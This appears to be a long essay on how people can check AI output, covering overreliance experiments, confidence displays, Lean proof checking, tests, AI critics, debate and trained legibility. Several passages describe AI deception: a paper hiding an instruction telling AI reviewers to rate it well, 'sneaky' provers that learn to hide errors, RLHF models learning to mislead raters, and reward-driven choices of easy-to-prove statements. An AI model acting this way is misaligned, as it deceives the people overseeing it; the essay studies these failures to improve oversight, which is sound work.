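In the meal experiment, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. Their wish to use the system frequently was 3.62 with the forcing designs against 3.78 with immediate advice, and their trust was 3.72 against 3.91, but neither difference was statistically significant. Researchers often cite the experiment as evidence that users dislike being made to think, but the case for a trade-off rests mainly on a correlation. The more people liked and trusted the design they used, the worse they did when the AI was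 wrong. This could mean that effective designs are unpleasant, or that trusting people check less.

User satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an interface works. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists rated the same advice lower when it was labelled as coming from AI, although the label did not change their accuracy or how much they relied on the advice. A company that chooses displays by user ratings could easily pick one that lets more errors through.

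Forcing also helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys demanding mental work. On the meals that the AI got wrong, forcing helped people both high and low in this trait find the ingredient to remove. On the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement, people high in the trait improved from 2% to 11%, while the others went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

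### Showing confidence

A doctor should be able to use a confidence figure to decide which answers to check more carefully. For this, the figures should at least be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. For example, a system that gives 50 answers with 98% confidence and 50 with 82% is perfectly calibrated if 49 of the first group and 41 of the second are right, for a total of 90 out of 100.

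Yet the system hasn't marked any answer as wrong. Nine of its ten errors are among the 50 answers marked 82%, and nothing distinguishes them from the 41 correct ones. If a user who would get 60% of those 50 questions right on her own overrides the system on all of them, she ends up with 30 right instead of 41. She will probably never check the tenth error, because it is marked 98%. A system that marked every answer 90% would also be perfectly calibrated, but its figure wouldn't help her decide which answers to check. Calibration means only that the stated probabilities match how often the answers are right, so a calibrated system may still be unable to separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

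*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a fact-checking system built at Google DeepMind that searches the web and judges whether a sentence from one of the company's Gemini models is accurate. The researchers ran the system 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. This measure was fairly well calibrated. The system was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, which leaves about 236 errors. About 111 of those errors were among the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, and where it was right 60.5% of the time. The other 125 or so, more than half, were among the sentences it was more confident about, even though only about one in 13 of those verdicts was wrong.

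A system's confidence can still be useful for dividing work between it and people. Jain and colleagues sent the 280 doubtful sentences to people working without AI help and kept the system's verdict on the rest. The people's majority votes were right on 71.3% of the doubtful sentences, and overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be somewhat smaller elsewhere. Routing by confidence did not work on average in the experiment by Shi and colleagues, where people and models tended to find the same questions hard.

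It is less clear whether users should see the AI's confidence. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran studies with 1,626 online participants, who judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers selected examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person. For the review tasks, they offered bonuses that participants could not earn by copying the AI. People shown the AI's answer and its confidence judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone, so the pair achieved complementarity.

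In the fact-checking experiments, the confidence figure looked more harmful. Showing it with the verdict significantly reduced people's accuracy on the sentences the system got wrong, while showing the verdict alone did not. But the reduction with the figure only just reached statistical significance and the one without it only just missed, so the figure may have made little difference. Participants knew what the figure meant, because the instructions described it as the likelihood that the system had reached the right rating, but they couldn't determine from it whether a particular verdict was wrong.

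### One answer or several

Showing a doctor a second possible diagnosis should weaken anchoring, because she can compare it with the first, but it also gives her more to read. Bansal and colleagues tested a similar idea with reviews. One version highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer, and another also highlighted the words that supported the opposite answer. Highlighting both sides kept some people from following the AI's mistakes, but it was less helpful when the AI was right. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two versions.

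An adaptive display was designed to combine the benefits of both versions. It showed an argument for one answer when the AI's confidence was above its median, and arguments for both answers when it was below. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 it was more confident about and 18 of the 25 it was less confident about. The display made people agree with the AI less often on the less confident half, but their accuracy did not improve. The AI was still right on 72% of those reviews, so a suspicious user had to work out which seven answers to reject and then answer those reviews correctly herself.

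Studies of more recent models have not settled the matter. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw the model's top two answers to low-confidence questions did 17.4 points better than unaided people when the model was right. When it was wrong, they did 5.3 points better, which could be due to chance. The paper interprets this difference as overreliance, but correct advice should help more than incorrect advice even if people weigh both perfectly. It would be clearer evidence of harm if people did worse with advice than alone. That happened in the experiment by Shi and colleagues, where people saw up to three candidates, but not in this one.

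The same paper tested giving people smaller parts of the question without the model's answer. This avoided the asymmetry, but an interface that hides advice to prevent overreliance also hides good advice. When the model was right, these people scored 25.1 points lower than people who saw two answers, which puts them below people who had no help.

### The case against explanations

Many researchers expected explanations to solve these problems, but early experiments did not establish that they do. The researchers reasoned that a doctor who can see why the system suspects a tumour should notice when the reason is bad. In the experiments, people who received explained advice did better than people working alone, but Bansal and colleagues pointed out that in nearly all of them the AI would have done better still without the person. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored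 51.1% alone and 74.6% with help, while the AI scored 87.0%, so they could have improved simply by agreeing with it more often.

Their own studies removed this ambiguity by matching the AI's accuracy to people's. On the beer reviews, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer were 88% accurate, compared with 89% for those who saw only its confidence. Explanations made no significant difference on the other tasks. They generally made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. On the reviews, explanations written by a person did no better than automatic ones, so poor machine-generated explanations can't fully explain the lack of improvement. People seem to have taken the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without checking its content.

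The book reviews were an exception. Explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5 points on the reviews the AI got wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, and participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw the AI make obvious mistakes and became less ready to trust it.

Distrust after a visible error is well known from other research as algorithm aversion. In aviation, trust falls sharply after a first failure and recovers slowly. This distrust helped participants with the book reviews because they could do the task themselves. But a doctor who has watched the system mistake a rib for a tumour may discount a correct warning about something she can't see. Users notice the mistakes they would have caught anyway, so these mistakes are weak evidence of the system's reliability on harder cases.

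### Explanations that are cheap to check

The best defense of explanations came from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people accept wrong advice because checking it takes more effort than it seems worth, and that the explanations in earlier experiments barely reduced this effort. For example, reading an argument for an answer to a logic question takes about as much work as answering the question. On this account, people would use an explanation that made checking much easier than doing the task.

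In five studies, 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its route, which went through a wall whenever its answer was wrong. Highlighting the route made no clear difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50, which were laborious to solve unaided.

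The form of the explanation mattered too. Listing the same route as moves ("left, up, right") gave no detectable improvement over the bare suggestion, because people had to trace each move on the maze. When the display coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody followed a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw that version, with three wrong suggestions each, but zero in 45 is still good evidence that people can resist bad advice.

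Participants also overrelied less when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If a system is wrong on one maze in five, and a careful check always finds the error, checking is worth a fifth of the reward, which is 10 cents at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower. If the system is wrong on only one maze in a hundred, a check is worth half a cent even at the higher rate. By this reasoning, the better a system gets, the less effort checking must take for people to bother, unless the stakes rise as well.

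The maze studies show that explanations can help people spot wrong answers, but the conditions were favorable. The experimenters made sure that every wrong answer involved a route through a wall, which anyone who saw it would recognize as a mistake. Highlighted words in a review don't allow this kind of check, because a review can contain all the highlighted praise and still be negative. Similarly, a system that misreads a scan may point to a real shadow and describe it plausibly. If a program can detect the flaw, as it could with a route through a wall, the designer should also ask why the system offered the answer at all.

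Fact-checking lies in between, since a quotation from a web page is quick to read but may not settle the question. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of assistance with unaided work on the 280 doubtful sentences, using separate groups of about 72 people. Some groups saw only search results and quotations the system had selected. Others also saw its reasoning, verdict, confidence or combinations of these.

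People who saw the system's reasoning and verdict were correct 86% of the time when the verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided people, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. People who saw only search results and quotations were correct 79.3% of the time when the system's verdict was right, and did no worse than unaided people when it was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% unaided). Showing just the search results and quotations was the only form of assistance that significantly improved accuracy over all 280 sentences.

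This supports half of the defenders' case. The people who did best had material they could check, but they did better without the system's argument about what it meant. However, Jain and colleagues classified the cases by the final verdict, and a system can draw the wrong conclusion from a good source. In such cases, people were shown quotations that were good advice, but not the wrong verdict the system drew from them.

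### Users who differ and users who improve

A display that suits one doctor may mislead another. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that each participant's rate of overreliance stayed stable throughout the study, and that people who overrelied might use the same assistance differently from those who did not. Personality questionnaires predicted the rate only marginally, so a system would have to measure it while the person works. It could then, for example, ask people who often overrely to give their own answer before seeing the advice, and show everyone else the advice immediately.

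Such a measurement needs a lot of data. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a study of adapting assistance to a user's trust, each person worked on 30 problems, and the study measured how often people switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong. The calibrated assistant was right 71% of the time, so each user saw only about nine errors, and some of those were uninformative because the user had already made the same error. If a user follows five of nine wrong suggestions, her true rate of following wrong suggestions could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to well over three quarters. A system that errs once in a hundred cases would need about 900 cases to produce nine errors, and someone would have to identify them. Planting test cases with known answers is faster, but it takes up the user's time and may teach her to look out for tests.

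People also change as they gain experience. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiments with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on all the sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Search results and quotations no longer helped significantly on the doubtful sentences, and the full display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, now made people less accurate than they were alone. Jain and colleagues attribute this to practice, since better raters have less to gain from a system that is weaker than they are on these sentences. But the repeat was more precise, with about 471 participants per condition instead of 72, so the earlier benefit may have been partly chance.

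## Checking answers the user could not have produced

The people who did best in the fact-checking experiments had material they could check for themselves. Checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them to check, without knowing how the system found them or how often it is right.

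This advantage depends on the kind of claim. If the system reports that 8,053 has no such factors, the user has no pair to multiply. The obvious check is to try dividing by all 24 prime numbers below 90, which is the same work as answering the question from scratch. Similarly, a doctor can check a marked spot by looking at it, but to confirm that a scan contains no tumour, she has to examine the whole scan. To confirm that a treatment is the best available, she has to consider the others.

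Checking answers also takes time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that more computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating work, while the cost of verifying that work depends on human time and falls much less. The paper notes that the first widely used AI products made chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which people can check in seconds. Its argument rests on a theoretical model, so it doesn't show how large the gap between the two costs is in any actual profession.

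### When a check is worth the time

Suppose a system produces 100 outputs, of which 10 are wrong, and each uncaught error wastes 60 minutes of someone's time. Using the outputs unchecked wastes 600 minutes. If a check takes 4 minutes and catches 80% of the errors, checking everything takes 400 minutes and the two missed errors waste another 120, for a total of 520. At 10 minutes per check, the total is 1,120, so not checking would be better. These totals exclude the time needed to repair the errors the checker catches, and they hold only if she never rejects a correct output.

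In general, checking pays if

time per check < (share of outputs that are wrong) × (share of errors caught) × (cost of a missed error)

which here is 0.1 × 0.8 × 60, or 4.8 minutes. As with the mazes, the limit rises with the stakes and falls as the system improves, to 29 seconds if only one output in 100 is wrong.

Under this formula, the limit also falls when assistance makes people less alert. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, the share of errors caught fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's suggestions, a drop that would lower the limit from about 2.2 minutes to 1.2. The assistance would have to cut checking time nearly in half to make up for the additional missed errors.

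### Proofs that a program checks

The most complete mechanical check is a proof in Lean. A person or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks that every step follows from basic logical axioms. The user sees the theorem and whether Lean accepted the proof, so she doesn't have to read the proof, which she often couldn't do. Epoch AI describes an OpenAI model's solution to one of Erdős's problems that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The Lean version was that long mainly because the proof used a deep result that nobody had yet formalised.

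Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports a more extreme case. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code, too long for anyone to review by reading. The organisation that develops Lean ran its checker on the code and declared "full confidence" in the proof.

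Formal proof checking can be stricter than human review. The start-up Axiom Math used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the company reported 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers.

However, Lean checks only the theorem in the code, which may not be the one the user has in mind. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor) therefore tells mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if an AI system writes the code. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The code in the example makes this claim about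 all of Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. That claim is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as a properly written statement.

Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover this slip, because Lean wouldn't accept a proof of a false claim. A slip that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the code required *n* to be both greater than 5 and less than 5, no *n* would qualify, so the theorem would be true whatever it claimed about *n*, and Lean would accept a trivial proof. Only a reader who compared the code with the intended theorem would notice the mistake.

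That comparison can be a lot of work. Axiom's statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those for the sporadic groups. The post considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for accidental mistakes, since a careless definition would probably have made the theorem false. The proof is less reassuring if the system that writes the definitions is rewarded for proofs that pass, because it could learn to prefer statements that are easier to prove.

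Other loopholes are simpler to close. Lean has a keyword, "sorry", that lets an author leave a gap in a proof, and it also lets authors add axioms, so a reviewer has to look for both. Someone also has to run the code, which can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic produced 13 million lines proving Fermat's Last Theorem, the blog's author ran out of memory and borrowed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The kernel can also have bugs, and at least one has let it accept invalid reasoning. But programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

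Even if the theorem is the right one, the Lean proof may not match the proof that people read. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for fluid flow, together with a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the two proofs do not correspond. An AI system can change the argument while writing code that Lean will accept, so the code can be correct even if the written proof has a gap. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs.

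Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithfully translating mathematical prose into code is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, because the prose can be ambiguous. This suggests that no program will ever reliably check such translations for every text, though it doesn't prevent a mathematician from checking a particular one.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results, and that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If a referee needed 20 hours for each manuscript, which is only a guess,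 one person would need about eight years of full-time work to review them all.

Lean could remove much of this burden, but only some of the manuscripts came with Lean code. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results were formalised, while Xena reports around 45% of the papers and Quanta Magazine a third of the results. These figures may differ partly because the sources count different things as formalised. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, which leaves about 252.

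One of these 38 papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that has been open since 1960. Lean has checked a corollary from the same paper, which the Xena post calls an impressive achievement in its own right. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorem, but a reader who sees verified code next to a paper on an old conjecture could easily assume that it does. To avoid this, the interface could show, for each manuscript, the exact theorem that Lean has checked beside the one that the paper claims.

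OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes the cause as a sign error, which broke an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. None of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting theorem statements. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI.

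Only three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, mostly because people had checked so little in one day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the manuscripts without Lean code. The Xena post's author had no reason to expect failures in the others, but wrote on 12 November that nobody had yet systematically tested whether their code compiles and states the right theorems. Mathematicians have rejected a few of the manuscripts but have not confirmed the collection as a whole.

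Readers of the papers themselves often got stuck. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI garbage that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive about those he looked at, and found that they cited other mathematicians better. For results without Lean code, this kind of reading is the only check. OpenAI had conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) that such research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

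### Software tests

Testing gives programmers a mechanical check that takes much less work than a proof but covers much less. The programmer supplies inputs and the results she expects, and a computer runs the program and reports which tests pass. She can do this without being able to write the program herself. But a sorting program that accidentally deletes repeated items will pass every test in which no item appears twice.

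*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) showed how much a small set of tests can miss. The researchers took HumanEval, then a standard benchmark of programming problems, and expanded its tests about 80-fold. AI models' measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%, because some programs that had passed the original tests were wrong.

A programmer can also test for a property instead of listing the expected results. For a sorting program, she might require that the output be in order, and have the computer test it on thousands of random lists. But a program that always returns an empty list would pass, since an empty list is never out of order. She also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. As with a Lean statement, the computer can check only the requirements she writes down, and an AI system that is rewarded for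 passing may produce a program that violates one she forgot.

### Linked sources

Most factual answers can't be checked mechanically, but a system can link each claim to a source. The user then has to confirm that the source exists, supports the claim and is trustworthy. A program can check whether the source exists, and this check is increasingly necessary. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* cites an audit in which Maxim Topaz and colleagues found that about one in 277 biomedical papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a publication that doesn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023.

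Checking that a source supports a claim is harder than checking that the source exists. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang examined four search products that answered questions with citations. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Those products are long out of date, but the same kind of error still occurs. A user who sees a link after a sentence may take it as evidence without opening it.

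A user who opens every link still can't see what the system left out. It may have found five studies for a treatment and three against it, and cited only the five. She could notice this only by doing the search herself, which is the work she wanted to avoid. Linked sources are therefore better for catching invented claims than for catching omissions.

### Critiques written by AI

An AI system can also look for faults in an answer and give the user a list of possible problems to check one by one. This replaces a vague question ("is this summary good?") with narrower ones ("does the article really give a different date?"). In *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people who saw a model's critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than people who did not.

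*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) extended the method to code. The researchers had people insert bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe them, then trained a critic model on these examples. On ChatGPT's own bugs, evaluators preferred the critic's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the critic caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. However, it also reported bugs that did not exist. People who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer of these false reports, so they contributed mainly by rejecting false alarms.

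An AI critic may miss a flaw in an answer, possibly because it shares a blind spot with the system that wrote it. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence for this reason. In tests by Shi and colleagues, two models' errors were more closely correlated with each other (0.60) than with people's (0.41).

The critic may also raise a false objection that the user can't assess. Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check a prominent result from OpenAI's manuscripts. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*, the model dismissed the result as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. This response doesn't establish whether the result is sound, because the model might have found a real gap or just reacted to an implausible claim. A critique helps a non-expert only if it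 points to a specific fault that she can see for herself.

An answer can also include text meant to influence the critic directly. Retraction Watch describes a scientific paper containing a hidden instruction to give it a good review, set in tiny type the same colour as the graph behind it. A human reader would miss the instruction, but an AI reviewer might read and follow it.

### Two systems arguing before a judge

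Debate gives each side a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and training both to win. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie in these debates.

Suppose one system gives a total for 1,024 invoices and another disputes it. The first must state a total for each half of the pile, and the second picks the half it considers wrong. They repeat this with smaller and smaller piles until, after ten rounds, a single invoice is left. To settle the dispute over the whole pile, the judge only has to read that invoice and check ten additions. If the original total was false, then at every round either at least one half also has a false total or the halves don't add up, so an honest challenger can always lead the judge to a visible mistake.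 If the total was correct, an honest defender can give true figures throughout, and the judge will find no mistake.

Many disputes between debating AI systems can't be narrowed down to a step the user can check. Barnes and Christiano (2020) described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater splits the argument for a false claim into many plausible steps and an equally capable honest opponent can't find the faulty one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a protocol that prevents this under certain mathematical assumptions, but it isn't known whether real arguments satisfy them. Debate also fails if both systems make the same mistake, because neither will challenge it.

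Debate experiments with human judges have mostly used reading comprehension. The judge answers a question about a long story that only the debaters can read. In an early attempt, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found that reading one argument for each answer did not help judges. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which used human debaters and several rounds of argument. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after "consultancy", in which a single expert argued for an answer that might be wrong.

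In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the debaters with AI models. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. But these judges lacked information, which the debaters could supply by quoting passages that a program confirmed were in the story. A user reading one of OpenAI's manuscripts has the whole text but can't follow it. When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on tasks where the judge was weaker but had all the information, its advantage over simply answering the question was inconsistent. Their judges were AI models, so people might have done differently.

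In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested debate on subjects closer to real disagreements, asking people to judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. People's judgements were about 10% more accurate after a debate between two AI systems than after advice from a single system. The improvement was 15.2% for people who started with mainstream views, but only 4.7% for sceptics, who most needed correcting.

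### Scoring non-experts against experts

These experiments all depend on someone knowing the right answer. "Sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, provides for this by using a task on which an AI system could do better than non-experts, but experts can still judge its work. The non-experts try to get good answers out of the system using some form of assistance, without help from the experts, who score the results at the end. If the non-experts come close to the experts' answers, the same form of assistance might also work once the system has overtaken the experts.

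Bowman, Hyun and colleagues made a first attempt in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants answered exam questions and questions about long texts by chatting with a model they knew was unreliable. They did better than the model alone and better than they did unaided, a result called complementarity, but worse than experts. The model was weak by current standards, and participants could often catch it contradicting itself.

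Sandwiching becomes harder as systems approach the experts' level, because the experts make mistakes too. Shi and colleagues accepted sets of questions if at least 90% of the reference answers were right. If a system is also right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and its errors are unrelated to those in the answer key, it would disagree with the key on 18 questions and be right on nine of them. Changing all 18 answers to match the key would therefore do as much harm as good. Once systems pass the experts' level, researchers need tasks whose answers don't depend on experts, such as finding a bug that someone planted.

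### Training solutions to be checkable

Developers can train the system to write answers that are easier to check, instead of adding a critic or an opponent. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this with grade-school mathematics problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a much stronger model, the prover, for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in a "helpful" role and with wrong solutions in a "sneaky" role. They then trained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the cycle, so the verifier had to learn to resist increasingly subtle tricks.

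As training went on, people checking solutions under time pressure also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. The first result suggests that a small model can stand in for a human checker during training. The second shows that the same process produces a system that is good at hiding errors from people. A user who sees only the finished solution can't tell which role produced it.

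Training the helpful prover to be clear also limited its accuracy gain to about half that of a model trained for correct answers alone. But when the researchers trained for correct answers alone, people made nearly twice as many mistakes in checking the solutions. The method also needs problems with known answers, because training requires telling the helpful solutions from the sneaky ones. Nobody has shown that it works for research mathematics.

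Training a system to win people's approval can make its wrong answers harder to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined a common training method that rewards answers people rate highly. The training made the model better at convincing people but not better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading questions and 18.3 on programming. Kirchner and colleagues avoided this problem by making correctness part of the reward.

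### Answers that only time or taste can judge

For some tasks, users can't tell whether an answer is right until the outcome is known, even with the best available evidence. How sound a business plan looks, for example, doesn't reliably predict whether it will succeed. A single outcome also proves little, since a bad plan can succeed by luck. A standard statistical test needs about 200 independent decisions to distinguish an adviser who is right 60% of the time from one who is guessing between two options. A company that makes four such decisions a year would need about 50 years, and would have replaced the system many times by then. An interface can't shorten this wait, but it can help by recording each prediction before the outcome is known.

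Matters of taste have the opposite problem, because the user can judge the answer immediately. If she asks for a poem for her sister, she is entitled to decide whether it is good. Her opinion should carry less weight when she relies on taste to judge something else. For example, she may like a legal letter because it is clear and confident, even though it will lose her the case.

Even in mathematics, where Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, people must still judge whether it is new, interesting or worth a mathematician's time. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results in an earlier OpenAI paper used ideas from recent literature without properly citing them. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions that the October manuscripts answer, and suggested that the model had posed them itself.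 Infobae quotes Michael Douglas of Harvard as saying that the release began a new era for mathematics. Whether he is right depends on how many of the results other mathematicians use, which will take years to find out.

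## Building systems whose reasoning people can follow

A mathematician can learn from Lean that a theorem is true without learning why. Donald Michie, who gave the human window its name, thought such gaps in understanding would become dangerous as computers took over more important work. He also thought a better display could not close them if the system contained nothing a person would recognise as an idea. One of his main examples was a chess program that Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented at a conference in Toronto in 1977.

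### A table that played perfectly

Thompson's program had a king and rook, and its opponent had a king and queen. The queen's side can force a win from all but a few starting positions, and chess masters could normally do so against any human defender. Thompson had a computer work backwards through every possible position, about four million counting mirror images once, and record the best move in each. During a game, the program looked up the current position and played the recorded move, which delayed defeat the longest.

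Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion, and Lawrence Day, the champion of Canada, took the queen's side. *The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984) reports that they failed to win in many attempts, even though every position they faced was winning. Players learn to keep the king and rook together in this ending so that the king can protect the rook. The program repeatedly separated them because the table contained narrow lines of play in which separation delayed the loss.

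Berliner and Day wanted to know the ideas behind this defence, but nobody could tell them. Thompson knew exactly how he had made the table, but that didn't explain any particular move. An interface designer could have added a count of the moves left until defeat, or an arrow showing where the rook might go, but couldn't have displayed a plan because the program didn't have one.

### Too much to remember, too much to calculate

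A program could also play this ending by storing only the rules of chess and working out every line of play to the end. In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, van Emden and Vellino compare this program with Thompson's table. A person could read and fully understand the short program, but could never carry out its calculations. Anyone could use a printed copy of the table like a telephone directory, but its entries contain no reasons. The human window lies between these extremes, where a program stores and calculates little enough that a person can both understand it and carry it out.

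For the full game of chess, Van Emden and Vellino use an estimate of 10⁵⁰ legal positions and allow 10 bytes for each, so a complete lookup table would take 10⁵¹ bytes, or 10⁴² gigabytes. (They print 10³⁹, apparently a slip.) The program that calculates everything needs only about 10,000 bytes of code, and its working memory would fit in a mobile phone, but it would take hopelessly long to run even for the ending with queen against rook.

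A programmer can reach the middle by starting from either the table or the calculation. If she starts from the table, she can group the positions that have the same best move and look for features that identify each group, so that one rule replaces many entries. If she starts from the calculation, she can ask an expert to divide the ending into stages, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, and have the program look ahead only to the end of the current stage. If every position offers 10 moves, looking 20 moves ahead involves 10²⁰ lines of play, while four stages of five moves each involve a total of 4 × 10⁵.

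Van Emden and Vellino argue that programs in the middle should also be the cheapest to run, since programs that need extreme amounts of memory or speed require expensive hardware. That would give companies a commercial reason to build programs people can follow. However, they concede that even the cheapest computers can now hold Thompson's whole table, so the argument applies only to larger tasks.

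Moderate use of memory and calculation may be necessary for a program to fit the human window, but it isn't enough. Modern chess engines built on neural networks store far less than a complete table and examine far fewer moves than a complete search, yet their knowledge consists of numbers that nobody can read as rules.

### Telling a fault from a good decision

Michie was mainly worried about people who have to intervene in an emergency. Michie and Johnston imagine two supervisors watching an automated control system that does something as strange as separating the king and rook. The supervisors have to decide quickly whether the system has broken down or found a better solution than they would have. If it works from a table, querying it again will only give them the same answer.

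A good real-world example comes from Hoogovens, a Dutch steel company that put a rolling mill under computer control in the 1970s. The mill passed hot steel through a series of rollers, each of which had to run faster than the one before, and a mistake could stop the line. The operators stayed on as supervisors who could override the computer. At first they were tempted to intervene when the computer was working well, but after they learned to stand back, they failed to intervene when they should have.

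*The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (Shapiro, 1983) describes a computer-controlled mill whose productivity dropped below that of mills with traditional controls. An 18-month study recommended displays that would help operators predict the mill's performance and understand the computer's decisions, instead of only showing the state of the machinery.

This recommendation partly contradicts the view that a display cannot solve the problem. The mill's control system relied on mathematical models that engineers understood, so a display could show them. Displays may be enough when somebody already understands the ideas a system works with and the operators just can't see them, but Thompson's table is a harder case.

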